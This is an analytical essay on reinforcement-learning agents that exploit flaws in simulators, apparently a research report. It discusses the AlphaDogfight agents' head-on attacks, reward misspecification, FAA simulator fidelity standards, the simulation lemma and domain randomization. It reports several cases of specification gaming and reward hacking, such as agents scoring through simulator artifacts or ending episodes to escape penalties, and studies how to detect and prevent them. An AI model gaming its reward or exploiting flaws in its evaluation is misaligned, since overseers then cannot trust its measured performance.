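Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the tournament. It used only reinforcement learning. It trained its agent against more than 100 others with different goals and designs, according to The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*. In the competition, Heron's agent shot down other agents 213 times and lost 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Lockheed Martin's agent came second.

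Heron's agent then fought a pilot with the call sign "Banger". Peterson (2020), in *Rise of the Machines?*, gives his experience as more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, and he had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors. The agent won 5–0, and Banger never hit it. In the organizers' account, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, credit the result to quick kills at the merge, the moment when two approaching aircraft pass each other. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0. (In *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, Scharre (2023) gives Heron's score against the human pilot as 15–0, but DARPA and the organizers both give 5–0.)

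### How much practice the agents had

A widely repeated figure for Heron's training is probably wrong. *AI Versus Ace*, a news item on the contest, states that the agent had flown 4 billion dogfights, equivalent to roughly 12 years of combat experience. Twelve years is about 379 million seconds, so each dogfight would have lasted less than a tenth of a second. The two numbers are much more consistent if the 4 billion are time steps at which the agent chose an action. At ten choices a second, 4 billion steps take 12.7 years. Parts of Lockheed Martin's agent made decisions at that rate, so it is plausible for Heron's too.

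Twelve years of simulated flying would amount to about 1.3 million fights if every one lasted the full five minutes, and about 6.3 million if they averaged one minute. A fault that turns up once in a million fights has a 72 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 1.3 million fights and is almost certain to appear in 6.3 million. Banger, who flew five fights, had a 0.0005 per cent chance of meeting it.

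Lockheed Martin's agent seems to have needed far less practice. It had three separately trained low-level policies and a fourth policy that chose among them ten times a second. Pope and colleagues describe one training run of tens of thousands of engagements. In 50,000 fights, the same fault would have about a 5 per cent chance of appearing. The low-level policies had their own training, which took up to a month, so the true total is higher. But an agent evidently didn't need billions of fights to beat an expert pilot.

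### Where the head-on attacks came from

Heron's agent usually turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed and swerved at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Pilots in training are not normally allowed to come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly. Scharre adds that the agent learned this attack without anyone programming it.

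Lockheed Martin's agent also attacked head on, so the tactic was not a lucky find by a single agent. Its designers rewarded one low-level policy for getting behind the opponent, as pilots are taught to do, and penalized it for getting too close while chasing. They dropped both terms for the two "shooter" policies, and Pope and colleagues report that the shooters therefore learned to attack from all sides, including head on. The policy selector's reward also had no penalty for closeness. The agents attacked head on because it raised their score, and anyone who had worked through the damage formula could have predicted this.

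An attack that follows so directly from the rules need not depend on a simulator error. Whether it would also have worked in a real F-16 depends on which part of the attack is considered.

### A fault, a missing cost or a fair advantage

The attack might have relied on a software fault. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the trials for DARPA and had flown F-16s, said soon afterwards that some behaviour in the fights was peculiar and that the AI could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", according to The Next Web. He did not name an artifact, and neither the organizers' account nor Lockheed Martin's describes one. His 2021 slides, *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, nevertheless presented the competition as proof that AI outperforms people in some aspects of air combat.

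One way to test his suspicion would be to run the finished agents in a second simulator with different code, where a trick that depended on a bug in the first should stop working. Lockheed Martin's engineers accidentally ran a tiny version of this test when they moved their agent to a different type of graphics processor. Its outputs changed by about one part in a million, probably because the hardware rounded numbers differently. Over thousands of control steps, the differences built up enough to turn some wins into losses and some losses into wins. Because results changed in both directions, they don't show that the agent's average success depended on the original hardware. But a tiny change was enough to reverse a single fight, and a real F-16 would differ from JSBSim by far more than a rounding error.

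There is better evidence that the simulator left out some of the risks of attacking head on. Debris is the most certain omission. A pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris and wreck an engine, which is one reason for the 500-foot limit. The simulated fight ended when the opponent's health reached zero, so the winner never had to fly through debris.

It is less clear whether the simulator modelled collisions. Pope and colleagues do not include them in their list of ways a fight could end, and DeMay and colleagues do not mention them. Under the rules described, two aircraft could have flown through each other unharmed, though there may have been a rule that neither account mentions. The agent's swerves do not show whether such a rule existed. It may have swerved to avoid a collision penalty, or to start its next turn because the gun scored nothing inside 500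 feet.

If collisions had no penalty, the omission mattered a great deal. Two aircraft closing at 1,400 feet per second cover the last 500 feet in 0.36 seconds. Even if one began a turn at nine times the force of gravity (9g) at 500 feet, it would move less than 20 feet sideways before they met. If only one aircraft turned, it would have to start at about 1,160 feet to clear the other by 100 feet, and it would then miss the most valuable part of the scoring zone. In real aircraft, against an opponent who might swerve the same way, the attack would sometimes kill both pilots.

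The agents also took more risks with their own survival than most pilots would. In *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, Heron engineer Ben Bell told Sandboxx News that the company's agent gave equal weight to damaging the opponent and limiting its own risk, so it would accept a 51 per cent chance of a kill. The policy selector in Lockheed Martin's agent likewise had equal and opposite rewards for hitting and being hit. If failing to kill means being killed, an aircraft that accepts such odds has about a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving ten fights. This risk-taking came from the scoring, so perfect physics would not have changed it. It is reward misspecification if the aim is to imitate a pilot who wants to survive, but it may be sensible for a cheap, uncrewed aircraft. Bell said Heron could adjust the weighting.

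The agent's aim looks most like a fair advantage, since a computer may well aim better than a person in a real aircraft too. Bell attributed many of Heron's wins over Lockheed Martin's agent to Heron keeping its nose within one degree of the target when the other agent drifted outside that range. The ban on head-on gun attacks in training is a safety rule, so it does not show that such attacks fail in war.

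But the simulator made even aiming easier. At 500 feet, misjudging the target's position by 9 feet was enough to miss, and the agents received the exact position. Real bullets also take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim at where the target will be, whereas the simulated gun instantly damaged whatever the nose pointed at. This difference matters less in a head-on pass, where the target hardly moves across the view, than against a turning aircraft. Parts of the attack therefore relied on simulator errors, but nobody has shown that it would fail in a real aircraft, so it does not clearly meet the definition of a simulator exploit.

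### What Banger did with five attempts

Banger lost while flying more or less as the Air Force had taught him, whereas the agent used an attack that pilots do not practise. He had at least two reasons to fly this way that did not depend on recognizing the attack as a simulator artifact and refusing to exploit it. Years of training under the 500-foot rule had given him other habits, and he may not have been able to copy the attack at all. One fighter pilot told Scharre that the agent's shots were almost impossible for people.

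Banger's final fight offers some support for the rival view that people also adapt to a simulation's score. After four losses, he told the audience that the standard techniques were not working and that he would try something different. He said he had lost "a lot of life", meaning the simulator's health points, in the first turn. He then turned hard away from the agent's line of approach and survived the early merges, but still lost.

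His new tactic also benefited because the simulator did not reproduce g-forces. Sandboxx News reported that he made several turns at 9g, which would have exhausted a pilot in a real F-16 but did not strain him in a chair. Nobody can say whether he chose them for that reason, and real pilots do make such turns. Still, in his longest fight he too avoided a strain that real flight imposes, and he needed only five attempts to get there. This is too little evidence to show what pilots would do with months of practice and a prize for winning.

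### Other differences between the pilot and the agent

The contest was not designed to compare how people and learners treat simulator errors, and several other differences affected the result. Banger had to follow the fight by eye through a low-resolution virtual-reality headset, while the agent had direct access to the opponent's position and speed. The Decoder considered this a distinct disadvantage for Banger. APL tried to compensate with displays that gave him the same information as the agent, including the distance to the opponent and an enlarged image of its aircraft. He still had to find and read this information, which the agent received as numbers.

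Banger also felt none of the physical sensations of flight. The lack of g-forces spared him fatigue but removed a cue that pilots use. Peterson reports that the simulated aircraft had to stay within the limits of a crewed F-16, so the agent did not win by making turns that would have knocked a pilot out. Peterson also repeats a claim that the agent learned Banger's habits between fights. This is probably wrong, because according to *AI Versus Ace* the rules forbade agents to learn during the tournament.

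Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot* quotes Banger as saying that technology can think and react faster than a person "in a precise, pristine environment". On that account, the agent won mainly because the simulator was too clean. It had no sensor noise to slow the agent down and no physical danger to make a head-on attack unattractive. An agent can take full advantage of these conditions without exploiting any bugs.

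### From the simulator to a real F-16

Only real flight could show how much of the agents' skill depended on these conditions. DARPA planned to move from simulation to small drones, then to the L-39 jet trainer and finally to the F-16. Pope and colleagues proposed changing the simulator first, for example by adding domain randomization and imperfect or incomplete information.

The full-size flights took place in the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. AI agents first flew it in December 2022. In 2023, the X-62A flew a dogfight against a crewed aircraft while carrying people who could take over. DARPA confirmed the dogfight in April 2024, according to GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone*. In May 2024, Lockheed Martin's *X-62A VISTA* announced that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall had flown in the aircraft.

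These flights did not settle whether the agents' advantage carried over from the simulator. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reported that the Air Force would not say who won in 2023. A score alone would also be hard to interpret, because the agent that beat Banger owed much of its success to passes far inside the 500-foot limit and would have had to fight differently under ordinary training rules. The result would have reflected that change as well as any simulator error.

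In a project called Have Remy, Lockheed Martin and students at the Air Force Test Pilot School trained agents to evade missiles, in order to test the step from simulation to flight. According to Aerospace America, the team developed dozens of agents in simplified simulations with random variations, then moved the best ones to more realistic simulators. Students watched the manoeuvres from a simulator cockpit before they were tried in flight. At least five agents then flew the X-62A on about half a dozen flights in the autumn of 2025.

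On each flight, two people took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and let the agent fly. They took back control once the agent had dodged the missile or been hit, or if the aircraft exceeded its safety limits. In *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), Lockheed Martin reports more than 100 test points in total and claims "robust sim-to-real transfer". The company also tested software that compared how the agents behaved in the air and in simulation, and its engineers recreated what they saw in flight so they could correct the agents within hours.

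The participants agreed that the method had worked, but they have a stake in its success, and neither account includes figures for how closely the flights matched the simulations. There were also too few tests to reliably reveal rare failures. Lockheed Martin's agents trained on billions of simulated missions. If an agent did something dangerous in one mission out of 10,000, a hundred test points would have only a 1 per cent chance of showing it.

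Another limit is that the missile was still simulated. Have Remy replaced the simulated aircraft with a real one, so an agent that relied on impossible aerodynamics would have failed, but one that relied on a flaw in the missile model would have looked just as successful in flight over California as it had in training. Measuring how many missiles the agents avoided was not a goal of the project, and some scenarios were impossible to survive.

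Unfamiliar behaviour is weak evidence of a simulator exploit, as one manoeuvre in these flights shows. To go left, a pilot would bank left and pull, but an agent banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Pilots watching this in a simulator might well have suspected an artifact, but the real aircraft did it too. If training lacked anything, it was a penalty for the crew's discomfort. Javorsek's remark about peculiar behaviour in the 2020 fights should be read with the same caution.

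The most recent flights replaced the perfect information that agents had in 2020 with live sensor data. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 agents steered the X-62A towards an airborne target using data from an infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) later reported 27 successful intercepts over eight flights. However, an agent only has to reach an aircraft to intercept it, whereas Heron's agent had to keep its aircraft's nose pointed within one degree of an opponent that was trying to shoot it down. No published flight has tested whether an agent can do that with a real sensor.

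## Whether fidelity standards written for pilots can bound an optimizer's risk

Civil aviation regulators combine detailed measurements with pilots' judgement, which the Have Remy team also used, to decide whether a simulator is good enough for training. Whether those measurements could also bound the risk from an optimizing learner depends on which situations the tests cover and how much harm a small error can do.

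### How a flight simulator qualifies

The FAA's *14 CFR Part 60* (2016) contains the American rules for simulators that airlines and flight schools use to train and test flight crews. Many other countries base their rules on Document 9625 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency. Government and industry experts wrote that document, according to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016), which announced a large set of amendments that brought Part 60 partly into line with Document 9625.

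A simulator's sponsor, such as an airline or a training company, must supply data on the real aircraft, including the manufacturer's flight tests. In an objective test, the simulator reproduces a manoeuvre from those data, and its response must stay within a set tolerance. On a normal take-off, its airspeed must be within 3 knots of the aircraft's, its pitch within 1.5 degrees and its height within 20 feet, from brake release to at least 200 feet above the ground. In a normal climb, its rate of climb must be within 100 feet per minute or 5 per cent of the aircraft's. Another test, done on the ground, allows an error of 2 degrees in the rudder angle as the pedals move to their stops.

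In the subjective tests that follow, a pilot qualified on the aircraft flies every relevant task, from engine start to landing with a failed engine, and decides whether the simulator represents the aircraft "within the normal operating envelope". FAA evaluators also run their own tests. If the simulator passes, the FAA issues a Statement of Qualification that lists the tasks for which the simulator is suitable and omits any that nobody has tested.

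The 2016 amendments added rules for practising recovery from upsets, such as a bank of more than 45 degrees. These rules use the validation envelope, the range of flight conditions within which data support the simulator's model. The FAA divides a simulator's flight conditions into three regions. In the first, flight tests support the model and confidence is high. In the second, wind-tunnel data or other reliable predictions support it, and confidence is moderate. In the third, the model only extrapolates, and the FAA calls the result a "best guess". Upset training should stay within the first two regions, although the FAA accepts that the simulator may still be fairly reliable during a brief excursion into the third.

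The instructor must be able to see how reliable the model is during the manoeuvre. One way is to plot the aircraft's sideslip against its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, on a chart of the three regions. The instructor must also be able to see the trainee's control inputs and the aircraft's operating limits. The simulator must give the instructor guidance on how each upset scenario works, including any function the scenario degrades to produce the upset. That would cover disabled controls like those in the exercise that preceded the crash of flight 587.

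### Where the rules rely on people

Each part of this procedure depends on people at some point, either as trainees or as judges.

| Part of the procedure | Purpose | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|
| Objective tests | Match flight data in set manoeuvres | Trainees will use the controls roughly as the tests do |
| Subjective tests | Confirm that the simulator handles like the aircraft | A pilot will notice what is wrong while flying normal tasks |
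| List of qualified tasks | Keep training to what the simulator can represent | Trainees will attempt the task that the instructor sets |
| Envelope display | Warn of unreliable conditions | An instructor will stop the exercise or explain the error |
| Discrepancy log | Get faults repaired | Someone will recognize a fault and report it |
| Retesting | Catch changes in the simulator | New trainees will fly much like earlier ones |

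Instruments take the measurements in the objective tests, but the manoeuvres and control inputs are mostly ones that pilots produce. In the test of small pitch corrections, the inputs must be typical of minor adjustments on a landing approach. Tests of how the controls move and settle in flight use about a quarter to a half of the controls' full travel. Other tests push the controls to their stops, but on the ground. The AlphaDogfight agents set their controls 50 times a second. If a learner swung the controls from stop to stop at that rate in flight, none of these tests would represent the conditions, and a simulator that passed them all could still be badly wrong.

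The discrepancy log works because instructors want accurate training and so report simulator faults. An optimizing learner cannot report a fault, and if it exploits one, its designers may mistake the result for unusually good progress.

A simulator's sponsor must repeat the objective tests every year. Before using new flight-model software for training, the sponsor must notify the FAA, and it must also record new results for any test the change affects. For flight training devices, a simpler class of simulator, a typical FAA re-evaluation takes four hours. The evaluators run 8 to 15 objective tests in about a third of that time and spend the rest on subjective tests. No rule requires a retest when a new class of pilots arrives, which is sensible because the new class will probably fly much like the last. But a learner's next training run may produce a policy that behaves quite differently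 in the same simulator.

### What the 2016 amendments changed

Regulators improve fidelity standards when they learn of a weakness. The 2016 amendments followed a review of several airline accidents, including flight 587 and the 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407. The FAA concluded that poor simulator fidelity, or simulators' inability to support certain kinds of training, "may have been a contributing factor". In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The earlier tests mostly checked the speed at which a stall occurred and did little to check how the aircraft handled past the stall warning. The amendments introduced or improved standards for full stalls, upsets, icing, gusting crosswinds and bounced landings.

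For full-stall training, the simulator's model must now extend at least 10 degrees of angle of attack beyond the stall. The debate over that figure was about how far beyond the stall pilots are likely to go. CAE, a simulator manufacturer, wanted room for exceptions because a pilot who starts to recover should reduce the angle immediately. The NTSB supported the wider range, noting that the Colgan aircraft had reached 13 degrees beyond the stall. The FAA kept 10 degrees as the minimum and noted that the Colgan aircraft reached its highest angle of attack only after the pilot had repeatedly worked against the stick pusher, a device that pushes the control column forward to end a stall, for about 30 seconds.

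Ten degrees may be enough for pilots, who normally try to get out of the stall, but a learner whose score kept rising beyond that angle would have no reason to stop there.

Where flight data were scarce, the FAA relied more on human judgement. It dropped some of the proposed stall measurements for older simulators because the necessary data might not exist, but it still required an expert pilot to assess the simulated stall. The expert must have stalled a real aircraft of the same type, though a sponsor who cannot find such a pilot may propose another method. The expert's assessment is a reasonable substitute for the missing measurements when trainees will fly the same few stall exercises as the expert, but it offers little protection against behaviour that the expert would never think to try.

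Supporters of fidelity standards can cite the amendments as evidence that standards get updated, and the new information for instructors does address a weakness that flight 587 exposed. Critics can reply that the standards were updated only after people had died. Airline industry guidance on simulator data had recommended modelling 10 degrees beyond the stall since 1986, 30 years before the FAA required it. Operators who wanted to use existing simulators for the new training then had until March 2019 to comply, at an estimated cost of $72.7 million.

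The delay would matter even more with optimizing learners. Pilots' behaviour changes slowly, so a lesson from one accident remains useful for the next generation of trainees. An optimizing learner may exploit a different fault in its next training run, as the search for carbon structures did.

### How much a small error can cost

If testing could guarantee a small simulator error in every situation, Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma would bound the resulting error in a policy's estimated value. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) restates the lemma and tightens its bound.

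The lemma measures error by total variation, the share of the probability that the simulator gives to the wrong next states. Let δ be the largest such error in any situation. If δ is 0.001, the simulator and the real system agree on at least 99.9 per cent of the probability of what happens next, whatever the state and the action. Suppose also that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the simulator calculates rewards correctly. Then for any policy, its real return J and its simulated return Ĵ satisfy

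|J − Ĵ| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. With δ = 0.001, the two returns differ by at most 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9, so a policy that scores 80 in simulation will score at least 70.1 in reality. With δ = 0.01, the bound is 99, which says almost nothing about a return that must lie between 0 and 100.

The bound grows so quickly because an error at one step can affect every later step, and at this discount about 100 steps determine most of the return. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this growth as quadratic in the effective horizon and contrasts it with errors in the simulator's rewards, which do much less harm. A reward error of 0.001 at every step changes the return by at most 0.1.

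The original lemma is too pessimistic for larger errors, however. In effect it adds another δ of wrong probability at each step, and after enough steps the total exceeds 100 per cent. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the probability is still right. At least 1 − δ of it survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ survives t steps, and the expected reward at step t can be wrong by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ. Adding up the discounted errors gives

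|J − Ĵ| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

They also construct a pair of two-state systems whose returns differ by exactly this amount, so no smaller bound can hold in general. The table compares the two bounds at γ = 0.99.

| Largest error per step (δ) | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Twice Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
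| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |

The last column applies to an optimizing learner. Both bounds concern a single policy, but a learner chooses among many. The simulator may score the policy that is best in reality too low by the full bound and another too high by the same amount, so the policy that wins in simulation can be worse in reality than the best one by up to twice the bound. At an error of 1 per cent per step, the learner could therefore lose almost everything, even under the improved bound.

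A simulator that is 98.9 per cent right at every step can still lead a learner to choose a worthless policy. Suppose policy A really receives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 100, but the simulator wrongly gives it a 1.1 per cent chance at each step of falling into a state with no further reward. Policy B really receives no reward, but the simulator wrongly gives it a 1.1 per cent chance at each step of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever. The simulated returns are 47.9 for A and 52.1 for B, so the learner chooses B.

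Longer tasks need even greater accuracy. A fight in the AlphaDogfight Trials could last 300 seconds, or 15,000 steps at 50 control settings a second. With an error of 0.001 at each step, the lemma guarantees only that at least about three ten-millionths of the probability is still right at the end. That guarantee would be worthless, though the real fight might still go much as the simulated one did, since many errors do not matter or cancel out.

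### Why a tolerance is not an error bound

Part 60's tolerances do not provide a value for δ, because they are in knots, degrees and feet, whereas δ is a probability, and no change of units can convert one to the other. A simulator without random effects predicts exactly one next state. If the real aircraft always ends up a hundredth of a knot faster, the predicted and actual distributions do not overlap, so the total variation between them is 1, its maximum, even though an error that small would be excellent in a flight simulator.

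Dann and colleagues suggest that in such cases it is often better to use a measure that accounts for the distance between states, such as the Wasserstein distance. An error of a hundredth of a knot then counts as small. But a bound on the return also requires a limit on how fast small differences grow. Suppose the simulator adds an error of 0.01 knots at each step and any existing difference grows by 1 per cent per step. The simulated speed is wrong by 1.7 knots after 100 steps, which is within the take-off tolerance, and by 144 knots after 500 steps.

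The error can be much smaller than this for a stable aircraft, because the aircraft's own dynamics reduce small differences. Part 60 also compares whole manoeuvres rather than single steps, so a simulator that passes has kept its accumulated error small for that manoeuvre. Passing doesn't guarantee a small error for a different sequence of control inputs. Error is even harder to bound in collisions, where no modest growth rate holds because two nearly identical states can have entirely different outcomes if the objects touch in one and just miss in the other. Many of the best-known simulator exploits have depended on contact.

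### From accurate tests to coverage

No finite set of tests can check every situation, so testers measure the average error over the situations they try. Suppose a simulator is exact for 99.9 per cent of the time pilots spend in it and wholly wrong for the other 0.1 per cent. If wholly wrong counts as an error of 1, its average error over that time is 0.001.

This resembles the first example for the simulation lemma, and it works just as well for a policy that flies as pilots do. The original bound still holds if δ is the average error over the conditions the policy visits, with later steps discounted, so the returns for such a policy differ by at most 9.9. But a policy that spends half its time in the faulty conditions meets an average error of 0.5, which is 500 times larger. The formula then gives 4,950, although the scale ends at 100. The simulator and its test results are the same in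 both cases.

Coverage is how far the conditions in which a simulator was tested include those that a policy visits. One way to put a number on it is to divide the share of time that the policy spends in each condition by that condition's share of the testing, and to take the largest ratio:

C = max [policy's share / tests' share].

The policy's average error is then at most C times the average error in the tests. In the example, if the policy divides its time among the faulty conditions as pilots do, C is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500, and 500 × 0.001 gives the error of 0.5. A policy with C = 2 would have an average error of at most 0.002, and its returns would differ by at most 19.8. If the policy visits a condition that the tests never include, C is infinite and the tests provide no bound.

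The same idea appears throughout the theory of learning from recorded data. In *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a second version of the simulation lemma has one term for the model's error and another for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) notes that guarantees for learning from a fixed set of data often assume mild distribution shift, meaning that the learned policy stays fairly close to the data. This assumption is fairly safe when ordinary pilots use a flight simulator, because people who trained in similar ways will visit similar conditions. An optimizing learner undermines it, because its search will lead to conditions where the simulator is wrong and the rewards are inflated.

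Testing would also be unlikely to find such a fault. If testers drew conditions at random from those that pilots visit, 15 tests would have a 1.5 per cent chance of including a faulty condition, and 100 tests would have a 9.5 per cent chance. A 95 per cent chance would take about 3,000 tests. Regulators choose their tests deliberately, which should work much better for faults they know to look for, such as poor handling in a stall, but does not help with faults nobody has imagined.

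### Adapting the standards to a learner

Part 60 could still be a starting point, because it already has a boundary, a set of tests and a rule for repeating the tests. For an optimizing learner, all three would have to depend on the learner's policy as well as on the simulator.

The boundary is the easiest to adapt. The simulator already has to calculate whether the aircraft is inside its validation envelope to show the instructor, so designers could have it end a training run whenever the policy leaves the envelope. They would have to set the score for an early ending carefully, because one of the legged-robot policies learned to end its episodes at once to escape a penalty. They would also have to enforce the same boundary on the real aircraft. Finally, they would need to remove the tolerance for brief excursions. An instructor can treat an occasional excursion as harmless, but a learner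 that gained from the extrapolated region could leave the envelope for half a second in every second and spend half its time there.

A harder problem is that the envelope describes only part of the simulator. The example chart in Part 60 has two dimensions, angle of attack and sideslip. If each has 10 bands, the chart has 100 cells, and engineers can plausibly find data for most of them. A policy's situation may also depend on speed, height, flap setting, engine power, three rates of rotation and the recent movement of the controls. Adding those eight variables, with 10 bands each, brings the total to 10 billion cells. A policy can therefore stay within the plotted envelope while combining the other variables in ways that no flight test has. The envelope also describes only the aerodynamic model, so a bug in the ground-contact code or the simulator's timing could occur well inside it.

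Confinement therefore has to be combined with tests in the conditions that the policy visits, as Dann and colleagues recommend. They argue that matching the real system everywhere is usually infeasible and unnecessary, and that accuracy matters most in the region that near-optimal or adversarial policies can reach. They would like evaluators to report, among other results, the largest difference between real and simulated returns across a set of policies that the simulator's developers did not use to build it.

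Engineers could record the policy's states and actions in simulation, pick some at random and compare the simulator's next states with those of the real aircraft. They would not have to let an untested policy fly, because the average-error version of the lemma works for the states that a policy visits in simulation as well as for those it visits in reality. But they would need many comparisons. If 300 independent samples revealed no fault, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the visited conditions were faulty. To get that share below 0.1 per cent, where the lemma's bound is 9.9, they would need about 3,000 samples without a fault. This might be feasible with a small robot on a test bench, but with an aircraft near a stall it would be slow, expensive and dangerous.

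Engineers could not test some states on the real system. For example, once the PhysX fault has thrown a can out of its basket, no engineer can get a real can into the same state by having a robot let go of it. A state that the real system cannot reach is a strong sign of a simulator error, but engineers would have to distinguish it from a state that is merely difficult to set up.

Each new training run would require new tests, because earlier results apply to a new policy only to the extent that it visits the same conditions. Dann and colleagues make this cycle part of how they build the simulator. One algorithm searches for the policy whose real and simulated returns differ most, another corrects the simulator with data from the conditions that policy visits, and the two steps repeat. In small control experiments, this reduced the simulator's prediction error in the regions that mattered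 by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The method requires real data from each new region, which is much harder to collect from an aircraft than in such experiments.

If designers keep training until a policy passes, repeated testing can let an unsafe policy through by luck. Suppose each unsafe policy has a 5 per cent chance of passing this way. If the designers try 14 unsafe policies whose results are independent, there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one will pass. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to the test instead of the simulator. To guard against it, the designers would have to keep the test data out of training, draw fresh test conditions each time and report how many policies failed before one passed.

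The subjective tests are the hardest part to adapt. A pilot who flies the simulator in the usual way will not encounter the conditions that the policy does, but pilots could watch a replay of the policy's flight, much as they did for Have Remy. This would help them spot gross errors, but they could be misled by a manoeuvre that looks wrong and still works in the real aircraft, as one of Have Remy's did, and they could miss a subtle exploit that looks normal.

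With all these changes, a standard could limit the risk from a particular policy within a given set of conditions. The existing rules would do less for learners, but they would remove many gross errors in ordinary flight and prevent unrecorded changes to the simulator, which would make the remaining errors easier to trace.

### Rules for automated vehicles and aircraft

Part 60 applies to flight crew training, so it isn't mandatory for learned policies. Regulators of automated driving have written separate rules on when simulation counts as credible evidence. The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers who rely on simulation to address what it can do, how accurately it reproduces physical results, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what expertise its users need, and whether it suits the conditions in which the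 vehicle will drive. United Nations guidelines on validating automated driving take the same approach.

These rules come closer to coverage than Part 60 does because they link a simulator's credibility to its intended use. But they treat simulation as evidence about a finished driving system, and the intended driving conditions differ from the situations that training steers a policy toward. They do not expressly require manufacturers to remeasure the simulator's error in the situations each newly trained policy reaches. An assessor could ask for this as part of showing that the simulation suits its purpose, or could more leniently accept good accuracy on a fixed set of scenarios.

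The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a second version of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from collected data, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA's first formal proposal on trustworthy AI, from November 2025, appears to have the same limit, so it would not yet set detailed requirements for a policy that learned to fly by trial and error in a simulator.

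## Whether training methods can stop a learner from exploiting errors

A standard can rule out a policy that exploits its simulator, but only after training. Many roboticists accept that the simulator will always be wrong somewhere, and would rather change the training so that the learner doesn't benefit from exploiting the errors. Some vary the errors so that the learner can't rely on them, some penalize the learner wherever the simulator may be wrong, and some use measurements from the real system during training.

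### Noise that a learner cannot rely on

*Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) was an early test of how much noise a robot simulator should contain. The researchers measured the sensors and motors of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, built a simulator from the measurements and evolved neural networks to steer the robot. One task was to cover ground without hitting obstacles, and the other was to drive towards a desk lamp. For each task they ran five searches without noise, five with roughly the noise of the real robot and five with twice as much. They then ran the evolved networks on the real Khepera and scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation, out of ten.

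| Noise in the simulator | Average match, avoiding obstacles | Average match, seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are the researchers' own judgements, and each average covers only five networks, so the individual failures are more informative. One network evolved without noise always turned exactly ninety degrees in simulation, which kept the robot circling the arena and earned a high score. The real robot turned by a slightly different angle each time, so it could not keep to the circuit, and it ran into things because the network ignored the sensors on one side.

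A network evolved with double noise failed for the opposite reason. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both of its light sensors read slightly too low to drive the wheels. The extra noise was meant to hide the simulator's errors, but it became another error that evolution could exploit, because it occasionally pushed both readings over the limit and moved the simulated robot forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered on the spot and sometimes backed into the wall behind it.

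Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that noise has to vary between trials, not only within them, because a learner can come to depend on noise that is always there. He divided a simulator into two parts. The "base set" contains the few interactions between robot and world that the task needs and that the designer can model reasonably well. Everything else consists of "implementation aspects", arbitrary details that the program needs in order to run. The designer changes these details at random before every trial, so that no controller can consistently score well by using them. The designer also varies the base set between trials, but only by about as much as he or she thinks it may be wrong.

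This allowed Jakobi to use a very crude simulator. A Khepera robot had to drive up a T-shaped maze, pass a light on one side and turn towards that side at the junction. His program contained no junction. The simulated robot drove down one straight corridor, and the program then turned it through ninety degrees and placed it in the middle of another. That left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. When the sensors pointed at that part of the wall, they gave high readings in some trials, low readings in others and random ones in the rest. The corridor's width (13 to 23 cm), its length and the robot's starting angle also varied. The simulator took about 300 lines of code, and Jakobi reports that controllers which scored reliably in it were extremely robust in the real maze.

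The method depends on the designer knowing which details are arbitrary, and Jakobi admits that they can be hard to spot. If a real sensor returns values between 0 and 13, a program has to produce those values somehow, and a designer may not notice that the pattern within the range is invented. Nobody would have randomized the overflow that gave Feldt's aircraft brakes a perfect score, because nobody knew it was there. With too much variation, no controller scores reliably and evolution produces nothing.

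### When randomization removes the reward for an exploit

Domain randomization extends this idea to physical parameters such as mass, friction and delay. A little arithmetic shows which exploits it should remove. Suppose an honest policy scores the same in every variant of the simulator. A trick scores b points more than the honest policy in a share p of the variants, and c points less in the rest. Its average advantage is

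pb − (1 − p)c.

Suppose a trick gains 20 points in simulator variants where it works and loses 10 points where it fails. If it needs one narrow range of friction and works in 5 per cent of the variants, its average advantage is 0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 10 = −8.5 points, so the learner should drop it. If it relies on a bug common to every variant, it keeps its full 20-point advantage, however many variants the designer adds.

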